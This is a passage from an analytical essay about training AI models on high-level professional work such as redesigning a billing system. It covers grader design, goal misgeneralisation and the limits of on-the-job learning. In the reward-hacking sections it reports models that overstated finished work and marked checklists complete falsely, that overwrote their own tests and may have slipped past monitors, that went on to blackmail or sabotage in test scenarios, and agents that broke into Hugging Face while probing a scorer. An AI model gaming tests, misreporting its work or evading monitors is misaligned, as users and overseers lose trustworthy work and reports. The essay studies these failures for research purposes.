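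The comparison is loose, because a model in training has no wage and doesn't get tired. But it can produce only a limited amount of text per attempt, and training strengthens whatever raised the score. Gu and colleagues expect reinforcement learning on test results to harm code quality because correct but poor code still earns a high reward. Whether it does depends on the displacement term. If the habits that make code pass its tests also make it easy to change, the term is negative, and rewarding test results improves both. The term is positive if copied code and special cases are a quicker way to pass. The theory doesn't settle which case holds, so it has to be measured.

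Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job, giving the parts that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. Gu and colleagues hope for a similar division, with models doing routine development and people deciding what to build and settling the difficult trade-offs. That would be useful, but it would leave the high-level work to people instead of training a model to do it. The work also may not divide so neatly, since engineers often learn where a boundary between components belongs by writing the code on either side of it.

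### Four drafts of one design decision

Suppose a task author wants to train a model on one decision from the billing job. The company is splitting its system into an invoicing half and a payments half. Both need to calculate tax, because invoices charge it and refunds give it back. The model must decide where to put the code that calculates tax.

In the first draft, the instruction is to split the system into the two halves without disrupting customers. The grader runs the existing tests and checks that each customer gets one correct invoice a month. A model can get full marks by copying the tax-calculation code into both halves. The next time the tax rules change, somebody will have to edit both copies and will probably forget one.

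The second draft adds an instruction to keep every business rule in one place, and the grader now checks for duplicated code. The model leaves the tax code in the invoicing half and has the payments half call it for every refund. Nothing is duplicated, but refunds stop whenever invoicing is down. Whether this matters depends on how many refunds the company makes and how long its customers will wait. The duplication check also penalises some good designs. A refund has to use the tax rate from the day of the sale, so the payments half may need its own record of old rates, which isn't a duplicate even though it looks like one. Engineers also accept some real duplication. Gu and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that code should appear three times before anybody writes a shared version.

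The author then tries to measure ease of change directly. After the model finishes, a second model carries out five prepared change requests, such as adding a new tax rate or allowing partial refunds, and the grader counts the files the second model has to edit. This grader is much better, and it catches the copied tax code from the first draft. But by choosing and weighting the five requests, the author has made the forecast that the engineer was supposed to make about which changes the company will need. If the company is about to start selling in Germany, differences between countries matter most, and a separate tax service is probably worth the extra work. If the company plans to sell off its payments half next year, a clean separation matters most, and copying the tax code might be the best choice.

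The fourth draft moves the forecast into the environment. A simulated finance director knows about Germany but mentions it only when asked, and a simulated head of operations wants refunds to go through within a minute. A rubric gives credit for talking to both and for a design that fits what they reveal. The author has to decide whose requirements take priority when the two conflict, and experienced engineers may disagree about that. The author also has to decide how to score a model that talks to everyone and recommends leaving the system in one piece, because a rubric that doesn't cover this answer might give the best attempt the lowest score.

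Each draft is better than the one before, and a model trained on many tasks like the fourth might well learn to ask about a company's plans before it draws a boundary. But to write the fourth draft, the author had to work through the whole decision for an invented company and record one engineer's judgement in the rubric. A model trained on this task learns that judgement, including any mistakes in it.

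Legal negotiation has the same difficulty. A grader could score a lawyer on the price she obtains and the number of requested clauses she gets into a supply contract. This ignores the damage that harsh terms do to a supplier the client depends on. The task could include a simulated supplier, and the grader could score its goodwill at the end. But clients also change their minds during a negotiation. A client who insisted on being the only buyer might happily give that up once he learns he can get faster delivery in return. A grader that counts the clauses he asked for at the start would penalize the lawyer for making a trade her client wanted.

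The outcome of a single clinical case is weak evidence about the decision, because outcomes also depend on luck. A frail patient can die after a well-judged operation or survive a reckless one.

### Three replies

Human professionals work from incomplete instructions too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid per box to carry boxes across a room. If a vase is in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that law, custom and her reputation supply terms that nobody wrote down. Rich and Waters argued that software requirements work the same way. Nobody can write enough to constrain an adversarial programmer, but a client can leave a great deal unsaid when the programmer tries in good faith to do what the client meant.

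This weakens the claim that work must be written down in full before anyone can do it well. A manager's vague request therefore doesn't by itself refute the first premise, that someone can state the task. But this reply depends on good faith, which reinforcement learning doesn't reliably produce. The woman with the boxes expects to pay for a broken vase even if her contract doesn't mention it. A model in training is penalized for breaking the vase only if the grader checks for it, and if the straight path is quicker, attempts that break the vase may score higher. Omissions in the grader matter more the longer training optimizes for high scores.

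Another reply is that a model may infer intent from its broad training, so a current model would hardly need to be warned about the vase. In 2018 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treated the ability to consult shared norms as a research problem. In 1992 Rich and Waters wrote that conversation in natural language was far beyond artificial intelligence, and they saw no hint of a system that could be expert in every field. Today's language models converse easily and have some knowledge of nearly every profession.

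This weakens the claim that the model has only the instruction to go on, and so also supports the first premise. Broad training helps most with knowledge that many organisations share. But in the astropy case the models missed even a common convention, though those models are now old. A model can't learn from broad training that the company is about to enter Germany, but it can learn that a company's expansion plans affect where tax code should go and are worth asking about, which is a large part of what a senior engineer knows on her first day in a new job.

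The last reply is that the grader only needs to rank attempts usefully. The GRPO update worked through earlier uses only the differences between attempts at the same task. Rudner and Toner describe an experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip without anyone having to define one, from several hundred human judgements about which of two videos looked more like a backflip. Experts can often apply standards they can't explain, as Naur's compiler writers did when they recognised the bad proposals at once.

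This weakens the claim that a grader has to capture everything that makes the work good, and so supports the second premise, that someone can grade attempts. The ten-hour example shows how much a partial grader can achieve. Suppose the grader gives full credit for $\sqrt{t}$ but only a fraction $w$ of the proper credit for $\sqrt{m}$, perhaps because its rubric is rough. The score is then highest when $10w^2/(1+w^2)$ hours are spent on maintainability.

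| Credit for maintainability, $w$ | Hours on maintainability | Value of the work | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.16 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 3.83 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.24 | 5% |
| 1 | 5 | 4.47 | 0% |

Even a quarter of the proper credit halves the loss. The square roots exaggerate this effect somewhat, because they make the first few minutes on a neglected part extremely valuable. The calculation also assumes that the grader responds to real maintainability. If the grader responds to features that only resemble it, such as short functions and plenty of comments, the extra hours go into those.

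The people best able to rank designs are also scarce. In Naur's story they were the few who had written the original compiler, and training needs far more comparisons than they could make. A larger group of less expert judges would be enough if their mistakes were random, since random mistakes slow training but largely cancel out over many attempts. But if most judges share a mistake, such as preferring the design that looks tidier today, more comparisons will train the model to produce tidy designs, whether or not those designs can accommodate the next change in the tax rules.

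## The case that the right training task does not ensure reliable work

Suppose a developer overcomes these difficulties and has tasks that closely resemble the billing job, with a grader whose scores experienced engineers usually accept. A model that scores well on these tasks may still do poor work for a real company, for three reasons. The job may contain situations that weren't in training. Different habits can earn the same training score, and some of them may fail outside training. Training also strengthens whatever the grader rewards, which can include a convincing report of work the model didn't do.

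### Situations missing from training

Say a company's billing work consists of five equally common kinds of assignment, and the training covered four. A model that succeeds 95% of the time on those four and 50% of the time on the fifth has an overall success rate of

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.86$$

A developer who tests the model on new tasks of the four trained kinds measures a 95% success rate, but the company gets 86%, which means nearly three times as many failures. The fifth kind of task, which the model wasn't trained on, accounts for 10 of the 14 failures in every hundred assignments. More training on the other four kinds, even if it eliminated every failure on them, would raise the overall rate only to 90%. Raising the success rate on the fifth kind from 50% to 75% would bring the overall rate to 91%.

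Small differences like these add up over a series of assignments. If each assignment succeeds or fails independently, a system with a 95% success rate has a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right, while one with an 86% success rate has a 22% chance.

The arithmetic supports Erdil and colleagues' proposal to make training environments more varied, because covering the fifth kind would help more than perfecting the other four. But whoever writes the tasks has to notice that the fifth kind exists. If every simulated company in training charges a fixed monthly fee, a company that charges by usage may look much the same to them. The 50% is also only an assumption, and a model that transfers its skills well to untrained work would lose much less.

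### Different habits with the same score

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns ten points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent couldn't memorise a route because the game generated new levels automatically. It learned to reach the coin reliably.

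The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running right had earned the same score as seeking the coin in every training level, and was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but acts as if it had a different goal from the one rewarded in training. The grading in training was correct, since it gave points only for the coin.

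A success rate can hide this fault, because an agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests this small advantage may come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59% figure might think the agent was seeking the coin and often failing.

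In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns points. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although most of the extra keys were useless. Professional work also has many intermediate steps that matter only because they serve a later goal. If the simulated finance manager always knows the answer in training, a model could learn to ask the finance manager instead of learning to find out who knows.

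More varied training can help a lot. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the usual corner until the goal's position in training varied over quite a large area.

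In all these cases the researchers knew which feature to vary. The CoinRun levels already differed in layout, but this didn't prevent the fault. Similarly, a model trained on a thousand simulated companies with different products and code could still learn to trust the test suite if every company had a complete one. The model might then do badly at a company whose tests are ten years out of date.

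D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found a related problem in image recognition. They trained 50 models on the same images by the same procedure, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training such as the starting weights. The models performed almost identically on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on altered versions of the images.

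| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

All the models did worse on images unlike those in training, which is the problem of missing situations again. A different problem is that the models' accuracy varied over twenty times as much on pixelated images as on standard ones, and a model's score on standard images barely predicted its score on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well in testing but behave differently elsewhere.

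They found the same thing in a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which they trained ten times with different random starts to the last stage of training. Two of the models estimated risk about equally well on photographs from the four types of camera used in training, but made markedly different errors on photographs from a fifth type. A clinic with the fifth type of camera could not have used the original test scores to choose between them.

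These systems are older and much smaller than current language models, which begin reinforcement learning with broad knowledge of what people want from an invoice. That knowledge may steer them towards the intended habit. The experiments show that a system can score well despite having learned a bad habit, but we can't infer from them how often this happens in current coding models.

### Work that looks finished

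The evidence about current language models is more direct but less controlled. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described models that oversold their work, played down or left out problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They did this mostly on large or difficult tasks, and on tasks a program can't easily check. He calls this apparent-success seeking, a tendency to make work look finished and good when it isn't.

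In one case, Greenblatt asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a code repository to asynchronous operation, so that the program could do other things while waiting and a user could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't add a way to interrupt the program, and it didn't test anything. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code, and the model described the leftover functions in its report as a way to preserve compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

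He tried several fixes. He made the model go through a checklist before stopping, but it sometimes marked the checklist complete when it wasn't. A second model that reviewed the work caught many of the faults, but confident write-ups sometimes misled it too. He thinks measures tailored to particular faults eliminated about 80% of one problem and half of another.

This account rests largely on Greenblatt's own use of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and on other people's impressions, so it gives no general rate of failure. He says his use is unusual because he often gives models very hard tasks and lets them run unsupervised for a long time. He expects far fewer problems when an engineer works closely with a model on ordinary software. This limits the evidence, but a company that handed over the whole billing job would be using the model more like Greenblatt than like most engineers.

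Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, described similar behaviour when he used Claude to write a theoretical physics paper. Claude adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the actual errors. After some days of corrections, he asked it to double-check, and it reported no further mistakes. But when he had it draw a band showing the uncertainty in a result, it left out one source of uncertainty because the variations seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it look smoother.

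Greenblatt mainly blames the grading of hard-to-check tasks and suggests how it might produce these habits. A model may have scored better in training when it skipped the parts where a failure would be obvious and didn't mention skipping them. Penalties for long attempts could have taught it to stop early. If failed tests lowered its score, it may have learned to avoid thorough tests that could fail. He calls these explanations guesses.

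The GRPO update described earlier shows how such a habit could form. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a billing migration and leaves the same step undone in all of them. It discloses the gap in four of its reports and conceals it in the other four. The grader fails the four attempts that disclose the gap, and one of the others after finding the gap itself. The three attempts that pass each get an advantage of +1.29, and the five that fail each get −0.77. On average, the attempts that concealed the gap get +0.77 and those that disclosed it get −0.77. The update therefore makes concealment more likely, and it doesn't teach the model to do the missing step, because no attempt included it.

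The developer could give partial credit for admitting the gap. In this example the credit would have to be more than 0.75, the average score of the attempts that concealed the gap. If the grader were easier to fool, the developer would have to give even more credit for honesty, and at some point the model could score well by leaving work undone and saying so.

Greenblatt's post drew a lot of disagreement. One commenter from an AI company replied that current models don't strategically cover up their mistakes and generally admit them when asked. Greenblatt mostly agreed, attributing the behaviour to a mix of learned habits rather than a hidden plan. Other commenters thought many of his examples showed a lack of ability more than a wish to deceive, and he concedes that he often can't tell which it is. The client gets unfinished work either way, but a lack of ability is more likely to go away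 as models improve.

Another commenter compared the models with employees who hide mistakes to win promotion, and suggested that models would be easier to correct. Somebody else pointed out that much work that is hard to check now will be easier to check in six months, when its consequences are known, and that companies could train models on users' later complaints. This might work for a strategy memo with clear predictions, but it would help less with the billing system, whose faults might not show until the tax rules change.

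### A rival explanation

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a blog post from July 2026, addresses why reward hacking continues even though developers know about faulty training environments and keep repairing them. Its main suggestion is that models learn the wrong lesson about when to go back to the user. Some environments have no simulated user, so a model can earn a reward only by continuing to attempt the task, never by saying "I can't do this."

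Developers can add impossible tasks that reward the model for giving up, such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist. But the model discovers the problem with such a task almost immediately. If it never trains on tasks that prove impossible only after days of work, it may learn to report that it is stuck either early or not at all.

An engineer might also go back to her manager for many other reasons, such as when the request is unclear or unwise, or when she has changed a small detail and wants to check that this is acceptable. The post argues that different suppliers of environments probably reward different responses here, so a model has no consistent rule to learn. The model would then fall back on finishing the task by any available means, because that earns a reward fairly reliably across environments.

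The post also proposes that reinforcement learning strengthens an internal state resembling desperation. Models train mostly on tasks they usually fail. Anthropic has found that a state of this kind becomes active as tests keep failing and makes a model more likely to look for ways around them. Rewarding an honest success might therefore also strengthen the impulse to cheat. As evidence, the post cites an experiment in which researchers collected attempts from a model that had permission to cheat, removed every attempt in which it cheated, and trained a model on the rest. The trained model cheated much more than it had before this training.

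The post calls its explanations speculative and offers no direct evidence that simulated users are inconsistent. Its account could explain why a model cheats on an impossible task instead of reporting back. It doesn't explain as well why Greenblatt's models stopped early and cited time limits that didn't exist, because a model that had learned never to give up would be expected to keep working.

The two accounts also imply different fixes. If Greenblatt is right about the main cause, developers need graders that don't mistake a good write-up for good work. If the post is right, perfect grading of finished work would not be enough, because the people who build training environments would also have to agree on when a model should stop and ask. Inconsistent training on this point would be especially harmful in the billing job, where much of the skill is knowing when to go back to the manager.

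### Reward hacking in coding experiments

Researchers have tested what happens when coding environments contain a loophole, and which remedies work. In *Steering RL Training*, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, trained on programming problems in which its own code could replace the function that tested it. The instructions named the function but did not mention the loophole. Before training, the model used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, it learned to do so within about 80 to 100 training steps. After training, 79% of its answers failed the real tests and passed only the model's own replacement. Another 14% solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

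The researchers then tried three kinds of remedy. The first two use a monitor to flag suspected cheating during training. The developer then either penalises the flagged attempts or screens them out so that they do not affect the update. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that permits or even requests cheating. The developer later removes the instruction, hoping that the model will not cheat without it.

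| Remedy | Cheating after training |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Penalty, exact monitor | about 0% |
| Screening, exact monitor | 0.9% |
| Penalty, monitor with 90% accuracy | 15% on average, with one run of three taking up cheating |
| Penalty, monitor that reads the model's internal activity, with about 80% accuracy | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | varied widely between runs |

The best results came from an exact monitor, which the researchers could build only because they had a full set of real tests to compare against. They also tried a language model as the monitor, which is closer to what a developer would have for the billing job. Its accuracy fell to about 50% during training. Penalties based on its judgements still gave some protection, because it caught most of the cheating. But it also flagged so much honest work that the model being trained learned less about programming. With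 screening, the model learned to cheat in two runs out of three.

In runs where cheating spread, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and the end of training. The model's answers became much longer in one of these runs, and in another they seemed to contain more misleading comments. The model may have been learning to get past the monitor, but there were too few such runs to be sure.

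Models also differ in how readily they learn to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned several open models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked for exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used an exploit about 25% of the time and Qwen less than 5%. EleutherAI also had trouble getting mid-sized Qwen models to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning, which seems at odds with the rapid spread of cheating in *Steering RL Training*. That experiment had one simple loophole in every problem, while EleutherAI used 26 kinds of varying difficulty, which may explain much of the difference.

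More worryingly, cheating on tests may lead to other misbehaviour. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned reward hacking in coding environments went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and giving the model hints about how to cheat.

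Jose and Stastny then put the models in invented situations unrelated to programming. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat misbehaved more often in these situations, while models that had gone through training without learning to cheat showed no such increase. The hints and incorrect tests made the training artificial, so the results can't show how far cheating spreads to other behaviour in ordinary training.

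Inoculation prompting prevented most of the spread in both studies. The models still cheated on the programming problems, but Jose and Stastny's otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that two METR staff members and Greenblatt spent at OpenAI's offices. It concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. According to Greenblatt's own summary (2026), the agents spent days trying to get the scorer to accept false solutions.

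One would expect this behaviour from agents whose training had rewarded high scores however they were achieved, but the investigation did not trace it to their training. The Decoder reports that METR afterwards called for independent inquiries into such incidents, to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the misbehaviour.

### How much better graders and alignment training help

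Developers can reply that these faults belong to particular training runs and that they are learning to remove them. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported less reward hacking over the preceding year. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes a recent open model, reports that early versions looked up published fixes for the faults they were supposed to repair. The developers added training examples based on these cases, set up the environments to keep published solutions out of reach, and audited the model's behaviour throughout training.

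Cleaning up the environments is not enough by itself. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that models find new shortcuts as they improve, some of them hard to anticipate. The researchers therefore had a second model monitor how the first one reached its results. Both papers deal with repairing faults in existing software, where looking up the answer is fairly clearly cheating. It is harder to say what would count as cheating in designing a new billing system.

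Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives a more hopeful view of better grading. If a model is trying to score well, a small amount of careful grading late in training might quickly redirect its efforts towards better work. The article adds that such a model still does good work only where somebody might check. It also says that a model that does poor work on hard-to-check tasks may instead have had too little useful feedback to learn how to do them well.

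The evidence on alignment training, which aims to give a model good values as well as skills, is mixed. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a legitimate way to find faults in training environments. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to cheat on tests without misbehaving elsewhere, as with inoculation prompting. The trained model expressed the belief and defended it when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. A developer can therefore change the values a model expresses without controlling how later training affects its behaviour.

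In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the faults he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But he noted that Anthropic's later model Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to, about as often as earlier models, although Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released. He also thinks similar faults will very likely persist on work where experts often disagree and checking may be almost as hard as doing the job. Deciding where to divide a billing system is at least close to this kind of work.

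## The case that high-level work is close to general intelligence

Some researchers doubt that developers can fix these faults for one high-level profession and leave the others for later. They argue that a system able to do everything a senior engineer does could already do most other office jobs, so choosing the right training task would not make the project much smaller.

### AI-complete problems

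The researcher Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s. She modelled it on "NP-complete", a label for hard computing problems where a fast method for solving any one would give a fast method for solving them all. Erik Mueller used "AI-complete" in much the same way in his 1987 dissertation, where he applied it to daydreaming, arguing that a solution to one problem in artificial intelligence would solve the others. Most people now use the term more loosely, for any problem that seems to require general human-level intelligence.

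*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) gives a stricter definition, under which a problem that people can solve is AI-complete if there is a reasonably quick way to translate every other such problem into it. Computer scientists call this translation a reduction. A problem is AI-hard if an AI-complete problem reduces to it, whether or not people can solve it. The paper's example of an AI-complete problem is the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. The judge can put any problem to the machine as a question, so every problem that people can solve reduces to passing the test.

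To prove that the billing job is AI-complete, one would have to show that any problem people can solve could come up in it. Many could, since the engineer may have to read a German tax law, reassure a worried finance director, or estimate how many customers will leave if their invoices arrive late. But she can pass the legal question to a lawyer and still do her job well, while a machine in a Turing test has no colleague to pass it to. A proof would also need a precise statement of the job, which nobody has, so calling a profession AI-complete is a guess about what the work demands.

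### The argument

The reasoning behind the guess usually runs as follows.

1. High-level work keeps producing problems that the worker hasn't met before and that nobody could have listed in advance.
2. To solve them, the worker has to learn new things on the job and use judgement across many fields.
3. A system that does all of the work can therefore learn and judge in many fields, which is what people usually mean by general intelligence.
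4. So training a model for just this job is no narrower a project than building general intelligence.

Some people conclude from this that a system able to do all the work of one such profession could do any other intellectual work too. Others draw the weaker conclusion that other jobs require most of the same abilities. If only the weaker conclusion is true, a system could be an excellent engineer and a poor negotiator. Some of the abilities an engineer needs would then be specific to engineering, and training on engineering tasks could supply them.

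Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, made a version of the argument about training methods. He contrasted systems that developers optimise separately for each task, such as those that play Go and StarCraft, with systems that can understand new tasks with little or no extra training by generalising from earlier experience. The first approach resembles electricity, a general technology that still needs a specially designed device for each use. His example of the second was GPT-2, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word of a text and which then set records on other language tasks without training on them. He thought of the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, because the boundaries between tasks are partly arbitrary.

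Ngo expected training on each task to work well where data is plentiful. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars first, and thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. But he didn't expect it to produce a chief executive. A chief executive sets the company's direction, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Each of these tasks depends on the industry, the company's size and culture, its competitors and governments, and how all of them will change over decades. Ngo considered it virtually impossible to simulate all this in quantity, and there are far too few real chief executives to learn from.

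He didn't rule out that direct training could succeed with an enormous effort, but he expected systems that generalise to succeed first, after training on quite different tasks with plenty of data, such as following instructions in a simulated world. People similarly learn to run companies by generalising from other experience, since neither evolution nor childhood trained them to do it.

Ngo's argument supports the claim that high-level work overlaps with general intelligence more than the claim that the two are equivalent. He argues that general ability is the practical route to an artificial chief executive, but this leaves open whether a chief executive needs all of that ability. He also separates law from management, though both are high-level work, and a lawyer advising a client on whether to sign a contract has to know much of what the client's chief executive knows.

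The part about simulation is less convincing now that companies build simulated offices for training, which let a model practise on far more of the surrounding context than seemed possible in 2020. It is still doubtful whether a simulated market would respond to a bad strategy as a real one would.

### How much of the job is new

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gives an everyday example of the new problems that work produces. He describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been examining slides to decide whether each dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that classifying images is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that."

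Patel doesn't deny it, but he objects that this laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and that the biologist will soon have some other small task specific to her lab. Building a separate training process for each one wouldn't be worthwhile. He writes that workers do a hundred things a day that require judgement, awareness of the situation, or skills learned on the job, and that these differ from day to day even for the same person.

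Suppose a model's training has covered nearly all of these hundred things, and each has the same independent chance of being new to the model.

| Share that training covers | New things in a five-day week | Chance of a day with nothing new | Chance of a week with nothing new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 5 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 90% | 61% |

Even at 99%, the model meets something new nearly every week, which supports the first step of the argument. But it meets only about one new thing a day, so one experienced colleague could handle the exceptions from many such models, provided the models recognise them and hand them over. The argument for general intelligence therefore applies only to a system that has to do all of the job, rather than nearly all of it.

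Erdil and colleagues make the same distinction when they predict that software engineering may be among both the first and the last white-collar jobs to be automated. Compilers already generate nearly all the machine code that computers run. In 2000, a web page that kept loading as the reader scrolled required a lot of custom code, and by 2025 it required only a few lines. Employment of software engineers grew over those 25 years. Erdil and colleagues expect AI to have the same effect at first, with models writing most of the code and engineers spending more of their time deciding what an application should do, planning features, testing, and coordinating between teams.

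They use "full automation" to mean that technology companies no longer need anybody with engineering expertise. This would require what they call a "drop-in remote worker", which they expect only after AI has taken over a large share of other office work.

The first half of the prediction is easier to accept than the second. If automating the last part of engineering requires a system that can take on nearly any responsibility, automating the last parts of law and accounting probably does too. Engineering would then be fully automated at about the same time as those professions, not especially late. If high-level work is close to general intelligence, the hardest parts of many professions should be automated within a short time of each other. The argument would look much weaker if companies could do without engineers entirely while still needing nearly all of their lawyers.

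The small share of work left to people can also limit how much a company gains. If a system instantly does the work that takes up 90% of an engineer's hours, and she still has to do the other 10%, she can finish at most ten times as much work. At 99%, the limit is a hundred times. So a company could gain enormously from a system that falls well short of general intelligence, though the remaining work would still limit its output.

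Scientific research is more demanding because it can depend on methods and facts that nobody has discovered yet. Physicists on the Manhattan Project invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to estimate quantities that are too hard to calculate exactly. No earlier training could have taught them these methods. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve signals travel because some squid have nerve fibres large enough to hold an electrode, and somebody had to discover that fact first. A supervisor can't easily choose what a researcher should learn, since the supervisor would have to understand both the problem and what the researcher doesn't know. If an AI system depended on a person to choose each new thing it learned, it would do research little faster than that person.

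A billing migration rarely requires new mathematics. Most of what is new to the engineer is either a combination of familiar things or a fact about the company that she can look up or ask about. The case that the work requires learning is therefore much stronger for original research than for most senior engineering, although designing a new kind of system may come close to original research.

### Patel's dilemma

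Patel used the need for learning to challenge how laboratories were training their models. In late 2025 the laboratories were paying for environments in which models practised using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job by themselves. If they won't, he argued, general intelligence is not near, because people don't need to rehearse every program they might ever use.

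Models mostly don't learn in this lasting way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says that telling a model during a conversation that it did well doesn't change its weights. It compares a language model to the neocortex, the part of the brain that changes gradually. Models have no equivalent, it says, to the hippocampus, which lets people learn new information without overwriting the old. Many researchers consider this inability to keep learning a major obstacle to general-purpose AI, and some consider it the biggest. The limitation also has an advantage, because users could otherwise teach a model to be racist.

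Patel supports his case with a comparison by Beren Millidge, another writer on AI. In the era of expert systems, companies paid specialists to turn their knowledge into explicit rules for a program to follow. Millidge sees the current effort as a large-scale repeat, in which companies pay doctors and scientists billions of dollars to write questions, answers and worked reasoning for models to imitate. He reasons that a system with the core learning ability of a general intelligence would not need all this, so he moved his forecasts slightly later.

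The comparison with expert systems is more accurate about what it takes to build a model than about how the model performs. Expert systems tended to fail in situations their rules didn't cover. A model that imitates thousands of worked examples may learn something it can use on other tasks, though how much it learns is an empirical question. Patel's other example is robotics. With a little practice, people can do useful work by operating existing robots remotely, so the hardware is good enough, but developers have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes.

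Patel considers two replies. The first is that laboratories only need to train an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how to make models learn. Patel finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that a laboratory with this plan would have no reason to teach its models to make a consultant's slides. The second is that it is more efficient to train a skill once than to have every copy learn it for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on skills specific to one company.

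The dilemma depends heavily on the word "soon", which makes it weaker. A thousand tasks cost a laboratory only a few million dollars, and models outgrow many of them within months. Buying them can therefore pay for itself even if the laboratory expects models to learn on the job two or three years later. So the spending shows that models need this practice now, but it is weak evidence of what the laboratories expect in the longer run. If Erdil and colleagues are right that varied practice produces models that learn on the job, the practice wouldn't be pointless even if Patel's first possibility came true.

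A model may also be able to do much of its work without lasting learning. It can read a company's messages and code in minutes and keep notes in files for later sessions. This should work well for facts, such as the rule that refunds use the tax rate from the day of the sale. It is less clear that notes could hold the kind of understanding Naur's compiler writers had.

Some of Patel's premises look different now. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that models can often complete enormous programming tasks if checking the result is easy and takes few resources, and the work doesn't require many new ideas. The post predicts that by the end of 2026, models will succeed about half the time on tasks of this kind that would take a person years or even decades. Its author also raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research and development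 by the end of 2028 from about 15% to slightly under 30%, but warned that these guesses are unstable.

A model can therefore do very large pieces of work without learning on the job as a person does. This makes it less implausible that a model with poor learning abilities could still be useful as an AI researcher, though finding a new learning algorithm requires new ideas.

Patel also saw the laboratories' revenue as a sign that their models were nowhere near as capable as human workers. He estimated that it was four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. He rejected slow adoption of new technology as an explanation, arguing that companies hire skilled people all the time and that a truly human-like system would be easier to take on than a person. Rapid revenue growth has since narrowed the gap, but it is still very large.

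Patel's observation that models need practice in each skill has held up better. The laboratories' large data budgets in 2026 suggest that they still find this practice worth paying for. Patel expected a laboratory to release something called continual learning in 2026, but he expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years, so partial progress this year would fit his forecast.

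### Agents that build their own training

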